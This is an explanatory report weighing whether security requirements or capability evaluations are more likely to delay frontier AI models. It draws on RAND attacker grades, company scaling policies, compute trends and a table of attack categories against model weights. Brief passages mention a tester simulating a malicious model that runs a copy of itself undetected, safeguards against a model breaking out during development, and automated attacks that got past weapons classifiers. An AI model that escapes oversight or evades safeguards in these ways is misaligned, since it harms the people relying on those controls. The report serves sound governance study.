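# Security or Capability Evaluation: Which Is More Likely to Delay Frontier AI Models

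## How security requirements and capability tests can each hold up a model

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Companies that build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have written policies that require them to test what a sufficiently dangerous model can do and protect it from theft. Tests take weeks, but protecting a model from a determined thief can take far longer because it may require rebuilding computer systems and buildings and changing how people work. A company that follows its policy may have to hold a model back for either reason, and people who work on AI governance disagree about which is more likely to slow the development of powerful models.

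The question of what delays frontier models could be about what has delayed them so far, what would delay them if companies followed every standard they have written, or what should delay them. The answers can differ. For example, a security rule that no company follows has not delayed any model, but it might cause the longest delay if someone enforced it.

### Why nobody can recall a stolen model

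A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights until the model performs well, and the finished weights hold what the model has learned. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* why a thief would want this file more than anything else the company owns. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. These figures are for 2023 models, but the gap between them matters because a thief gets a trained model without paying to train it, and then pays only to run it. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which is how the numbers fit together, and RAND thought an attacker might infer that from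 the weights.

Ordinary users don't have access to a model's weights. They send text to the developer's servers and get text back, so the developer can block dangerous requests with classifiers (programs that sort text into allowed and forbidden), keep logs, close accounts and fix weaknesses as they are found. The developer can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machine. The US telecommunications agency NTIA noted that when developers publish weights, people can run them on their own hardware, which limits anyone's capacity to monitor misuse. The same is true of stolen weights. Training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much either, since a little further training can probably undo it, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) acknowledged.

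Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can make more, and the developer can't delete or alter any of them. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a model among the best of its time leaked irreversibly, based on press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Frontier weights run to terabytes, which helps defenders somewhat. A company can watch for or slow a transfer that large more easily than it can stop an engineer from remembering a design.

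Protections against misuse can therefore tolerate failure better than protections against theft, because a company cannot undo the theft of a model's weights by fixing its security afterwards. A misuse filter can let something through and still do its job if the company notices and fixes it quickly, and Anthropic's 2025 policy counted quick repair towards its standard for such filters.

### If a test finds danger, protections must follow

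Most of the companies' policies require stronger protection once a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve of these policies, the earliest from September 2023. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and the most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Eleven policies include measures to secure model weights, and all twelve include deployment safeguards, which are measures against misuse of a model through its normal interface. Nine state conditions for halting release, and eight state conditions for halting development.

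Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is no longer in force, but it sets out the steps more clearly than most. A new model got a full assessment if it was notably more capable than the last model to have had one. That meant either a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which combines the computing power behind a model with improvements in method, or six months' worth of better techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Staff then had, ideally, about a month to map how the model could contribute to a catastrophe, test for the abilities each route would need, and argue that the model fell well short of every threshold. If they could not make that argument, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. A threshold could therefore apply without proof of danger, because the tests were too weak to rule danger out.

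The requirements depended on which capability threshold a model crossed. A model that could give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree required ASL-3, a protection standard that covers both deployment safeguards and weight security. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic required the security half of ASL-3 but not the deployment half, along with a written argument that the company had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing misaligned goals.

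Capability tests and security requirements act more as consecutive steps than as competing causes of delay. A test with no consequence attached delays a model only for as long as the test takes, and a security standard that applies above a capability threshold causes no delay while every model stays below it. When the two are combined, a test result can start a long wait for better security, and either one could be blamed for the wait. It is more useful to attribute the delay to whatever work remains unfinished. If the result is in and the company is still rebuilding its network, security is the cause. A company that hardened its systems in advance can lose no time to security, even after the most alarming result.

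Security also affects what testing must cover. Because weights might leak, Anthropic's testers had to examine versions of the model without its safety training and leave a margin for capabilities a thief might add over the following months. With stronger protection against theft, they could have made less pessimistic assumptions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps capability thresholds but ties them more loosely to what the company must do.

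### Grades of attacker and levels of security

Calling a model "secure" means little without saying which attackers it is secure against. RAND interviewed 32 experts, most of them from government, the security industry and the AI companies, and defined five grades of attack, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). It matched each with a security level (SL1 to SL5). The grades describe operations rather than organisations. For example, a leading intelligence agency that mounts an OC4 operation every few days may reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets.

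| Attacker grade | Who typically mounts it | People and skill | Time and budget | Starting position | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited professional knowledge of security | Several days; up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1: likely to stop amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Professional hackers taking opportunities as they come | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks; up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2: likely to stop most opportunistic professional attacks |
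| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months; up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for insiders, real access to sensitive systems | SL3: likely to stop syndicates and insiders |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups in their routine work | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year; up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4: likely to stop most routine state operations |
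| OC5 | The most capable states, for their highest priorities | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years; up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access with decades of work behind them | SL5: a plausible claim to stop most top-priority operations |

The budgets rise a millionfold from the first row to the last. In the right-hand column, SL1 to SL4 each describe a system that will probably stop its attackers, but for SL5 RAND said only that someone could plausibly claim this. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that some of the work towards the higher levels might take years.

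RAND's experts largely agreed about what the two lowest security levels need, but they disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also offered its lists of measures as benchmarks, not as a compliance regime. Competent people may therefore disagree about whether a given company "meets SL3", which makes any estimate of how long the company would have to wait uncertain too.

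Company standards do not exactly match RAND's security levels. ASL-3 covered threats from criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not from state programmes that specifically target Anthropic or from insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's OC3 includes insiders with significant access, such as a senior member of the research team, so ASL-3 seems to fall a little short of SL3. For models that could automate AI research, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy refers to security roughly in line with SL4.

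Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, kept the five grades of attacker but renamed the weight levels WSL1 to WSL5 to make room for a separate scale for research know-how, which sits in people's heads, notes and conversations and is much harder to lock away than a file. They wrote that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how if it thought the weights were the likelier target. When a policy or a critic names a security level without saying what it protects, the level usually refers to the weights, as SL1 to SL5 do here.

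### Training, internal use and public release

A company can delay a model at three points. It can delay training, including the later rounds in which the model learns by trial and reward. It can train the model but delay internal deployment, meaning the company's use of the model for its own work. Or it can delay only the public release.

A model's weights can be stolen as soon as the first partly trained copy is saved. RAND therefore listed five settings that need protection: training, research on trained models, internal deployment, public access through the developer's servers, and installation on another organisation's premises. Only the last two involve release. Capability tests were developed out of concern about customers misusing a product, so they mostly take place after a model is finished and before it reaches the public. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*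 (2025) objects to that emphasis. It argues that testing before sale suits goods such as medical devices because their harm comes from wide use. A powerful model can do harm while it is still inside the company, through theft or misuse by staff, and testing just before release does little about theft.

OpenAI's policy can require security controls at an earlier stage than safeguards against misuse. It has two thresholds, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a "Critical" one could open unprecedented ones. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches High must have safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical must have them during development, regardless of release plans. According to the passages that METR collected, OpenAI must also have appropriate security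 controls while it is still developing a model that reaches High.

On paper, Anthropic's 2025 policy made the same distinction more sharply. If the company could not meet the security standard that a model required, and could not find a stopgap such as an isolated network for the weights, it would delete the weights and pause training of any model of comparable or greater ability. An unmet deployment standard could stop only the release, because the policy allowed training to continue if the security standard alone was met.

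Evaluation has recently begun to take place earlier in a model's development. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a 2026 interview page, describes METR's work on models still in use only inside companies. For that work, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a malicious model and trying to work out how to run a copy of itself undetected. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattack. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A finding about capability can evidently hold up training. Those safeguards were largely for keeping the model from breaking out during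 development rather than for preventing theft of its weights, though some of the same network and permission controls serve both purposes.

The effect of a three-month delay therefore depends greatly on the stage at which it happens. If only the release is delayed, the company can keep using the model to write code and run experiments, so the frontier may advance as fast as before. A pause in training delays every later stage. Rules that only require a company to report on its internal models don't cause delays by themselves. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, for example, if the company finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis and can keep using the model in the meantime.

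### When a requirement binds

A requirement is the binding constraint on a model if relaxing it would bring the model forward. Loosening any other requirement changes nothing.

Suppose a company has finished a model that its policy treats as dangerous. On the same day, it starts evaluating the model, building deployment safeguards, and changing its systems, buildings and working practices to make theft harder. In this invented example, the evaluation takes 4 weeks, the safeguards take 9 and reaching the required security level takes 52. If the company has to complete all three, it can release the model after 52 weeks. Hiring more testers to finish the evaluation in 2 weeks would not change the release date. If the company ignored its security rule, it would still have to wait 9 weeks for the safeguards, so it would save only 43 weeks.

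Everything in that example starts on one day, and in practice it need not. Hardening does not depend on having the model in hand, so a company that sees a threshold coming can begin early. If it begins *h* weeks before the model is ready, the delay becomes

delay = the largest of 4, 9 and (52 − *h*) weeks.

With a head start of more than 43 weeks, security work no longer determines the delay, although it is still by far the largest job. If a company instead waits for the test results before starting security work, the delay is 4 weeks of testing plus 52 weeks of security work, or 56 weeks. Each week cut from testing then shortens the delay by a week, because security work can start sooner. But faster testing can save at most 4 weeks, and modestly faster security work would save more.

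A long and expensive requirement may cause no delay if something else holds the model up for longer. For example, if the same company had to wait 60 weeks for the computer chips it needed to serve customers, removing the evaluation, safeguard and security requirements would not bring the release forward.

### The chance of a delay

The timeline takes for granted that the model has crossed a threshold and that the company obeys its rules. Neither is certain. For a given model, and for delays that arise through a policy of the if-then kind, the chance that security causes one is a product of three chances:

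P(security delay) = P(threshold crossed) × P(standard unmet, given a crossing) × P(the company waits, given both)

"Crossed" must include cases where a company cannot rule out a crossing, since policies such as Anthropic's treated the two alike. "Unmet" depends on how demanding the standard is, how good the company's defences already are and how early it started to improve them. "Waits" depends on whether anything makes the company keep its word, since it may instead adopt a stopgap, release a restricted version or rewrite the rule. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic's February 2026 version dropped its commitment to pause and turned RAND's SL4 into a recommendation for the whole industry. Such changes lower the third factor without affecting the first two.

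The formula for the safeguards that an evaluation triggers has the same shape:

P(safeguards delay) = P(threshold crossed) × P(deployment safeguards unfinished, given a crossing) × P(the company waits, given both)

An evaluation can also cause delay by its own length, whatever it finds:

P(testing delay) = P(the policy requires a test) × P(test unfinished when the model is otherwise ready, given that) × P(the company waits, given both)

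The probabilities in these formulas can't simply be added, because one model can face all three kinds of delay at once. When a single threshold triggers both security requirements and deployment safeguards, the first factor is the same for both, so any difference in their chances of causing delay comes from the other two factors. When a threshold requires only security, as Anthropic's threshold for an automated junior researcher did in 2025, crossing it can cause a delay through security but not through deployment safeguards.

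The last factor probably depends on the length of the wait, so the more security a company lacks, the less likely it is to stop and add it. A company that keeps its word loses a little ground to competitors if it needs 9 more weeks to finish its filters, but it may lose its place at the frontier if it needs 52 weeks of hardening. Anthropic gives much the same reason in its current policy for not binding itself unconditionally, saying that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

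An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the chance of a crossing is 0.8, the chance that the security standard is then unmet is 0.9, and the chance that the company waits to meet it is 0.1. Security then delays the model with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7%. Suppose also that the deployment safeguards are unfinished after a crossing with probability 0.6, and that the company waits for them with probability 0.9. Safeguards then delay the model with probability 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 43%, which makes them six times as likely as security to cause a delay. But the more likely cause of delay need not be the larger one. With each requirement taken on its own and the waits from the earlier example, the average delay per model is nearly equal, at 3.7 weeks for security (7.2% of 52) and 3.9 weeks for safeguards (43.2% of 9).

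If companies followed every written standard, the last factor in both formulas would be 1. Security would then delay the model with probability 0.72 and safeguards with probability 0.48. This reverses their earlier order, even though the model, the tests and the company's defences are unchanged.

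## Three answers to which constraint binds

Few writers on AI security or testing give probabilities like these, but most take a position on at least one of the factors. Some think companies will have to wait for security because it takes years to build. One argument for evaluation as the longer delay is that tests, and the safeguards that follow them, have to be repeated for every model. Other writers think companies won't wait long for either, and that competitors, chips and electricity determine the pace.

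### Security may arrive after the models that need it

The argument that security binds is mostly about dates:

1. An AI system that could do most of the work of AI research would be so valuable that the strongest states would make stealing it a top priority. Its developer would need security at or near SL5.
2. Such a system could exist as soon as early 2027.
3. SL5 requires buildings, hardware and staff that take years to prepare, so no company is likely to have it before 2028.
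4. A developer that has such a system but can't protect it must stop and wait, or its government must make it wait.

Therefore, security will delay the most powerful models by a year or more, which is longer than any other safety requirement will.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this argument in *Lock down the labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that the trillions America would invest in AI would not matter if China could steal the weights or the main research secrets.

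How capable a system must be before it needs SL5 is a matter of judgement. One suggested bar is a tenfold speed-up of AI research, which could mean two things. If AI methods improve ten times as fast, anyone who steals the weights also gets the means to catch up. If AI supplies ten times as much research labour but experiments still have to wait for chips, progress speeds up by less than ten times and the need for SL5 is less clear. In either case, protecting the weights would soon not be enough, and the developer would also want to protect its research methods and stop intruders from secretly running the model on the company's own computers.

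In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with deadlines, Anthropic considers it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its AI could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. In the newsletter issue *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also that they might not.

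The dates for security come mainly from the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 50 people from AI companies, their suppliers and government. Its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the default path SL5 will probably come after AI crosses the thresholds for automated research. The task force's draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers the requirements that take longest to meet and says companies had to start immediately to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, gives 2028 as the aim in her Foresight Institute profile, *Lisa Thiergart*.

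| Date | Capability or security | What the source expects or aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Capability | The earliest date at which Anthropic finds it plausible that its AI could automate the work of top research teams |
| July 2027 | Security | Anthropic's target for making a strong majority of the improvements on its list of key security measures |
| November 2027 | Capability | Superintelligent AI researchers might have arrived by then, according to Zvi, or might not |
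| 2028 | Security | The task force hopes that frontier companies will have protection against attacks by states, according to the Foresight Institute |
| 2028 or 2029 | Security | SL5 is possible if preparation began in 2026, according to Thiergart and colleagues |

The dates are one to three years apart, but the actual gap could be smaller or larger. Anthropic gave the earliest date it finds plausible rather than the one it considers most likely, and the task force's date assumes that companies started preparing promptly. The gap also depends on which security level a model needs. Anthropic's current policy recommends only roughly SL4 for automated AI research, so a company that met every written standard would have less to build than one that accepted the case for SL5.

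Anthropic's own work suggests that some of the preparation can go faster than expected. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that networks isolated from the internet were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built a prototype of its main research workflows under extreme security practices and had begun using some of the controls every day. But it had mostly studied how much isolation would reduce productivity, and had done little to bring physical security to the same level. Working habits may also be slow to change. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argued that Silicon Valley's "move fast and break things" culture is incompatible with the security that superintelligence would need.

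Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 report, proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the US government take on much of the work. Nevo thinks the country is years away from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states. Nevo argues that companies underinvest in security because they would bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromised model, and because a company that spent heavily on its own would fall behind its competitors. Nevo wants the White House to lead a national effort over the next two to three years, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. It would end with government-owned SL5 data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Smaller prototypes would come first, which could run models but not train them. They could take in a model whose importance became clear only after training.

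Nevo isn't predicting a delay. Nevo proposes creating the option of SL5, and says that having the option does not in itself slow AI down. The task force similarly wants companies to be able to switch SL5 on within three to six months of deciding to. If the task force succeeds, security may cause little or no delay. In the earlier example, deployment safeguards took 9 weeks. If switching to SL5 takes 13 to 26 weeks, a company that starts the switch 4 to 17 weeks before the model is ready will finish it at the same time as the safeguards.

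Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, makes the more demanding argument that America shouldn't let its companies push the frontier until they are secure against states. These companies often justify racing by saying that the country must stay ahead of China. Harjas replies that a state could easily steal an automated researcher from them, since security startups have broken into AI companies within hours. The American lead would then disappear just when the companies needed to use it for safety work. Theft is also a serious problem for a plan that the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, attributes to the blogger Scott Alexander and opposes for other reasons. Under that plan, responsible companies build very powerful AI as early as they can, then hold it back and work on its safety until less careful competitors are about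 to catch up. If the model were stolen, they would have less time for that work.

This argument is about what should happen, and it doesn't show that any company will stop. Luisa Rodriguez's introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, gives a reason to doubt that one will. Security experts at major AI companies reportedly told Kokotajlo that China had probably already got into their systems. Rodriguez adds that the companies weren't trying very hard to prevent this, because measures that might work would slow them down against competitors. If that is right, companies reject these measures because of the same slowdown that would make security the longest delay. The argument is therefore strongest as an account of what would happen if someone enforced SL5.

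### Every new model needs new tests

Hardly anyone argues outright that capability evaluation will be the main cause of delay. People who work on evaluation tend to call for better and earlier tests, and don't usually say how long a company will have to wait for them. But it is possible to reconstruct a case from the reasons companies give for holding models back:

1. Each notably more capable model needs a new assessment, because results from the last model don't show what the new one can do.
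2. The more capable a model is, the harder it is to show that it lacks a dangerous ability. A company that can't show this must act as though the model has the ability.
3. The company must then have safeguards against misuse before release, and it can't finish them until it knows what the model can do.
4. The wait is fairly short, and skipping it could cause harm that the public would trace to the company, so companies do wait.

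Therefore, evaluations and the safeguards they trigger will hold up more models than security will.

Two cases from 2026 fit this argument. Hersman (2026) wrote in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that Anthropic found the hacking ability of its Mythos 5 model hazardous enough to slow the model's release. OpenAI paused training in August over Astra. Both companies acted because of what their models could do, not because they had found the models' weights easy to steal.

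There is also some evidence that ruling out danger is getting harder. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Chris Painter of METR as saying that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that industry-wide confusion about how to measure AI risk was slowing preparations for AI-driven cyberattacks. Axios was writing about defenders' preparations, not release dates, but the same confusion would make it hard for a company to declare a model safe.

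Governments may add their own tests. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) describes an August White House meeting about a voluntary framework that would give the government 30 days to review models before release and test how well they break into computers. Whether this adds a delay depends on when the review starts. A 30-day review during the 9 weeks of safeguards work in the earlier example would add no time, while one that began afterwards would bring the total to about 13 weeks.

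This argument rests largely on repetition, because a company can use a secure data centre for one model after another but has to assess each model afresh. Suppose a company releases three models in two years, spends 9 weeks on safeguards for each, and spends 26 weeks hardening its systems once. Safeguards then take 27 weeks in total, one more than security, even though security caused the longest single wait.

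Anthropic usually won't start from nothing, although that sum assumes it always will. If a future model could help teams backed by experts make far deadlier weapons, the company plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider set of uses. Much of the existing work would carry over.

Testing the safeguards is also getting faster. Anthropic compared an automated attacker with human "bug bounty" hunters, who earn rewards for getting past its biological weapons classifiers. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the automated attacker beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 pairings and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had taken weeks to months. The comparison tested only safeguards, so it doesn't show that capability tests will speed up equally, but both kinds of testing contribute to the wait before release.

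Weak tests don't always make a company wait longer, either. Painter was commenting on Anthropic's belief that its safety plans needed to go into "triage mode", meaning it would focus on the worst risks because there isn't time to deal with them all. A company that can't finish its tests may test less and carry on. In that case, the lack of good measurements makes the company less likely to wait, even though it makes the model more likely to count as dangerous.

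The case that evaluation is the binding constraint is also stronger for public release than for frontier development. Anthropic's caution slowed the release of Mythos 5, whereas OpenAI's pause held up training.

### Companies can rewrite their rules, but they can't do without chips

People who think neither requirement binds point to how the companies behave and to what they run short of. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

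1. Companies write their own safety policies and can revise them.
2. A company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors, so it will revise a rule before it accepts a long wait.
3. Companies want more chips and electricity than they can get, and safety policies have little effect on the supply.

Therefore, competition and the supply of computing power set the pace, and dropping either safety requirement would bring powerful models forward very little.

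Much of the evidence about rules comes from Anthropic's revision of its policy in early 2026. Zvi read the new version as the end of an experiment in self-restraint that left "no commitments, only statements of intent", and contrasted it with what Anthropic's staff had said earlier. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, had written that the security conditions "could trigger a pause all on their own". Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, opened a prediction market on whether its commitments would ever force it to pause, and by April 2026 the market was trading at about 0%.

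As Zvi understands it, Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the revision, doesn't think that being unable to prevent the theft of its weights is a reason for Anthropic to slow down, even for a model that crosses its highest threshold for automated research. This contradicts the argument that security is the binding constraint, which requires a company to stop and wait when it can't protect its weights. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

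All this evidence is about one company, and Zvi was writing four months before OpenAI paused its training run. The pause shows that a company can voluntarily hold up an important model, at least for a while, but not that a company would wait a year for better security. Zvi promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period to its own serious disadvantage.

*Racing to Ruin*, a paper that Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 468*, offers a theory of why companies find it hard to slow down together. It models two companies competing to develop a technology. Each advance raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently reduce both companies' profits to zero. Both know how the risk grows, but they could still fail to agree to slow down. According to Clark, the outcome depends mainly on how much each company can see of the other's progress and whether it can trust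 the other to act rationally. A company that can't see what its competitor is doing has little reason to keep to a long security pause.

Some people inside the companies seem to agree that company policies aren't enough. Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Anthropic says that speed itself could become an important risk. By 15 January 2027, it plans to either publish options for governments to control the pace of AI development or explain why it has decided not to.

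#### How fast the supply of computing power grows

The figures on computing power come mostly from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI put the growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold. It found some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they weren't statistically significant.

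The leading companies have grown faster than the market. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that the data centres OpenAI used had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Chips also improved, so OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold each year. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

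This can't continue indefinitely, because the leading companies' share of the world's computing power can't exceed 100%. Epoch AI illustrates the limit by supposing that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and grow fourfold a year while the world's total grows threefold. After *t* years,

their share = 20% × (4/3)^*t*.

The share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five. After that, the companies can grow only about as fast as the world's total supply. To keep growing fourfold, they would need worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double every year. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop then, since chips and methods would still improve.

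Companies also have to divide their chips between training new models and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that the world's capacity to run models was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. The demand figure is very uncertain because it relies on indirect measures, such as the amount of text that Google's systems process. Li's more recent *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found faster growth in the capacity to run AI agents, but it was still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

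The shortage has already affected customers. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reported that Anthropic made subscribers use up their allowances faster at peak hours, while OpenAI began shutting down its video generator Sora as demand for its coding assistant surged. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, considers the shortage temporary. More than a trillion dollars of data-centre spending is on the way, and the shortage in the first half of 2026 came from sudden demand for one use, software development.

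Electric power may be harder to expand than chip production, since local governments can refuse permission for data centres. Huxiu's *当美国无法建设数据中心，会对AI产生怎样的冲击* (2026), a Chinese article on what would happen to AI if America couldn't build data centres, cites at least 21 large US projects cancelled between July and early November 2026, compared with 23 in all of 2025. It also reports that Anthropic listed bans on new data centres as a risk in its share prospectus.

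Huxiu then considers an extreme case in which the US stops every planned data centre that isn't yet under construction. Total capacity would level off at 120 to 150 gigawatts around 2028, compared with about 60 now for data centres of every kind. Huxiu estimates that effective compute currently grows 12 to 15 times a year. Better chips contribute a factor of about 2 and better methods a factor of about 3, which leaves a factor of 2 to 2.5 for the expansion of power. Without that expansion, growth would fall to about 6 times a year. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that even a complete freeze wouldn't stop AI development, though it would slow it considerably.

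Anthropic says a lack of computing power is what limits Chinese companies' ability to keep up with American ones. It has an interest in saying so, since it wants tighter controls on chip exports, but the claim fits other evidence that computing power matters a great deal.

Even so, a shortage of chips doesn't make safety requirements irrelevant. Chips may determine when a company can train a model, while security or safeguards determine how long it then waits to release it:

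release date = date training ends + longest wait that remains.

More chips would bring training forward, and faster safeguards would shorten the wait after training, so either would make the release earlier. Safety requirements delay the release unless the company can complete them while it waits for chips, or ignores them.

A strict security rule could make the shortage worse. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from other companies, and that Anthropic has agreed to rent an entire data centre from its competitor xAI. If a model could run only in SL5 data centres, its developer couldn't use most of that rented capacity until the owners had rebuilt their data centres. The developer would then seem to be short of chips, even though the security rule was keeping it from using chips it already rented.

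### The facts in dispute

Most of the disagreement comes down to seven factual questions, and each bears on a different part of the earlier formulas.

| Question | Why the answer matters | Part of the formulas |
|---|---|---|
| When will models be able to automate AI research? | The case for security needs this to happen before defences are ready. If it happens after 2029, SL5 may be ready in time. | The chance that a model crosses a threshold within a given period |
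| How well can companies already resist attacks by states? | Harjas and Nevo think they are far from able to. The better their defences are, the less there is to wait for. | The chance that the security standard is unmet, given a crossing |
| How much hardening can companies do in advance? | The task force hopes to cut the final step to between three and six months. If it can't, the wait may last years. | The chance that the security standard is unmet, and the length of the wait |
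| Can tests still rule out dangerous abilities, and how quickly? | If they can't, more models will count as dangerous. If they are slow, testing can cause a delay whatever it finds. | The chance of a crossing, which includes cases where a company can't rule one out, and the chance that a test is unfinished |
| How much work on safeguards carries over to the next model? | The case for evaluation is weaker if companies can reuse most of it. | The chance that deployment safeguards are unfinished, given a crossing |
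| Will companies wait if their competitors don't? | People who think neither requirement binds expect companies to revise their rules first. | The chance that the company waits, which appears in all three formulas |
| How scarce will chips and electricity be? | A severe shortage gives companies time to finish security work and safeguards before they can train or release a model. | None of the chances directly, but it sets the date when a model is otherwise ready, and so how much of a head start the company has |

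Whether security or evaluation is more likely to delay frontier models probably depends most on the willingness to wait, so people who agree about the dates can still make opposite predictions.

People also disagree about how much securing a model's weights would achieve if competitors could copy its abilities in other ways. This matters mainly to whether security should delay a model, but it also affects whether security will delay it, because a company is less likely to wait for protection it thinks will do little good.

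## What state attackers can do and how well the companies are defended

The argument that security will delay frontier models depends on states being able to do much more than the companies can stop. The best-known estimates of attackers' capabilities come from experts RAND consulted for its 2024 report. Evidence about the companies' defenses comes from outside reviews, Anthropic's own disclosures and two security incidents in 2026.

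### How RAND rated 38 kinds of attack

RAND listed 38 ways for a thief to get closer to a model's weights, in nine categories. It included an attack if there was public evidence that someone had carried it out successfully, if several experts testified that it had happened but the evidence was secret, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely. RAND relied on secret evidence for only a few of the most advanced attacks. According to RAND, attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 in the real world.

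| Category | Attacks | Examples | How far the experts agreed about feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting flaws in software | Largely, except about states with large stocks of unknown flaws |
| Using existing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff, cracking passwords | Largely |
| Undermining the access system | 4 | Weak encryption, deliberate backdoors | Largely |
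| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Wrongly configured systems, less secure copies of the data | Largely |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, copying a model through its outputs | They agreed that it was very uncertain |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching isolated networks, eavesdropping | Little |
| Physical access | 7 | Planted devices, armed break-ins | Little |
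| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with equipment or code the company uses | Little |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, getting an agent hired | Little, though most saw insiders as a serious risk |

The experts rated each attack's feasibility from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each of the five attacker grades. A rating is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation is to succeed. It combines the chances that the target has the weakness, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker will accept the cost and risk. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain.

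The imagined victim is an average technology company with basic (SL1) defences. For an attack that bypasses a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the victim also had that defence.

A rating is therefore not the chance that a state steals a frontier model. The leading AI companies have better defences than the imagined victim, and a real theft usually takes several successful steps. On the other hand, a state can keep trying. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a theft takes *k* steps and the state makes *n* attempts, then

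P(at least one theft) = 1 − (1 − *p*^*k*)^*n*.

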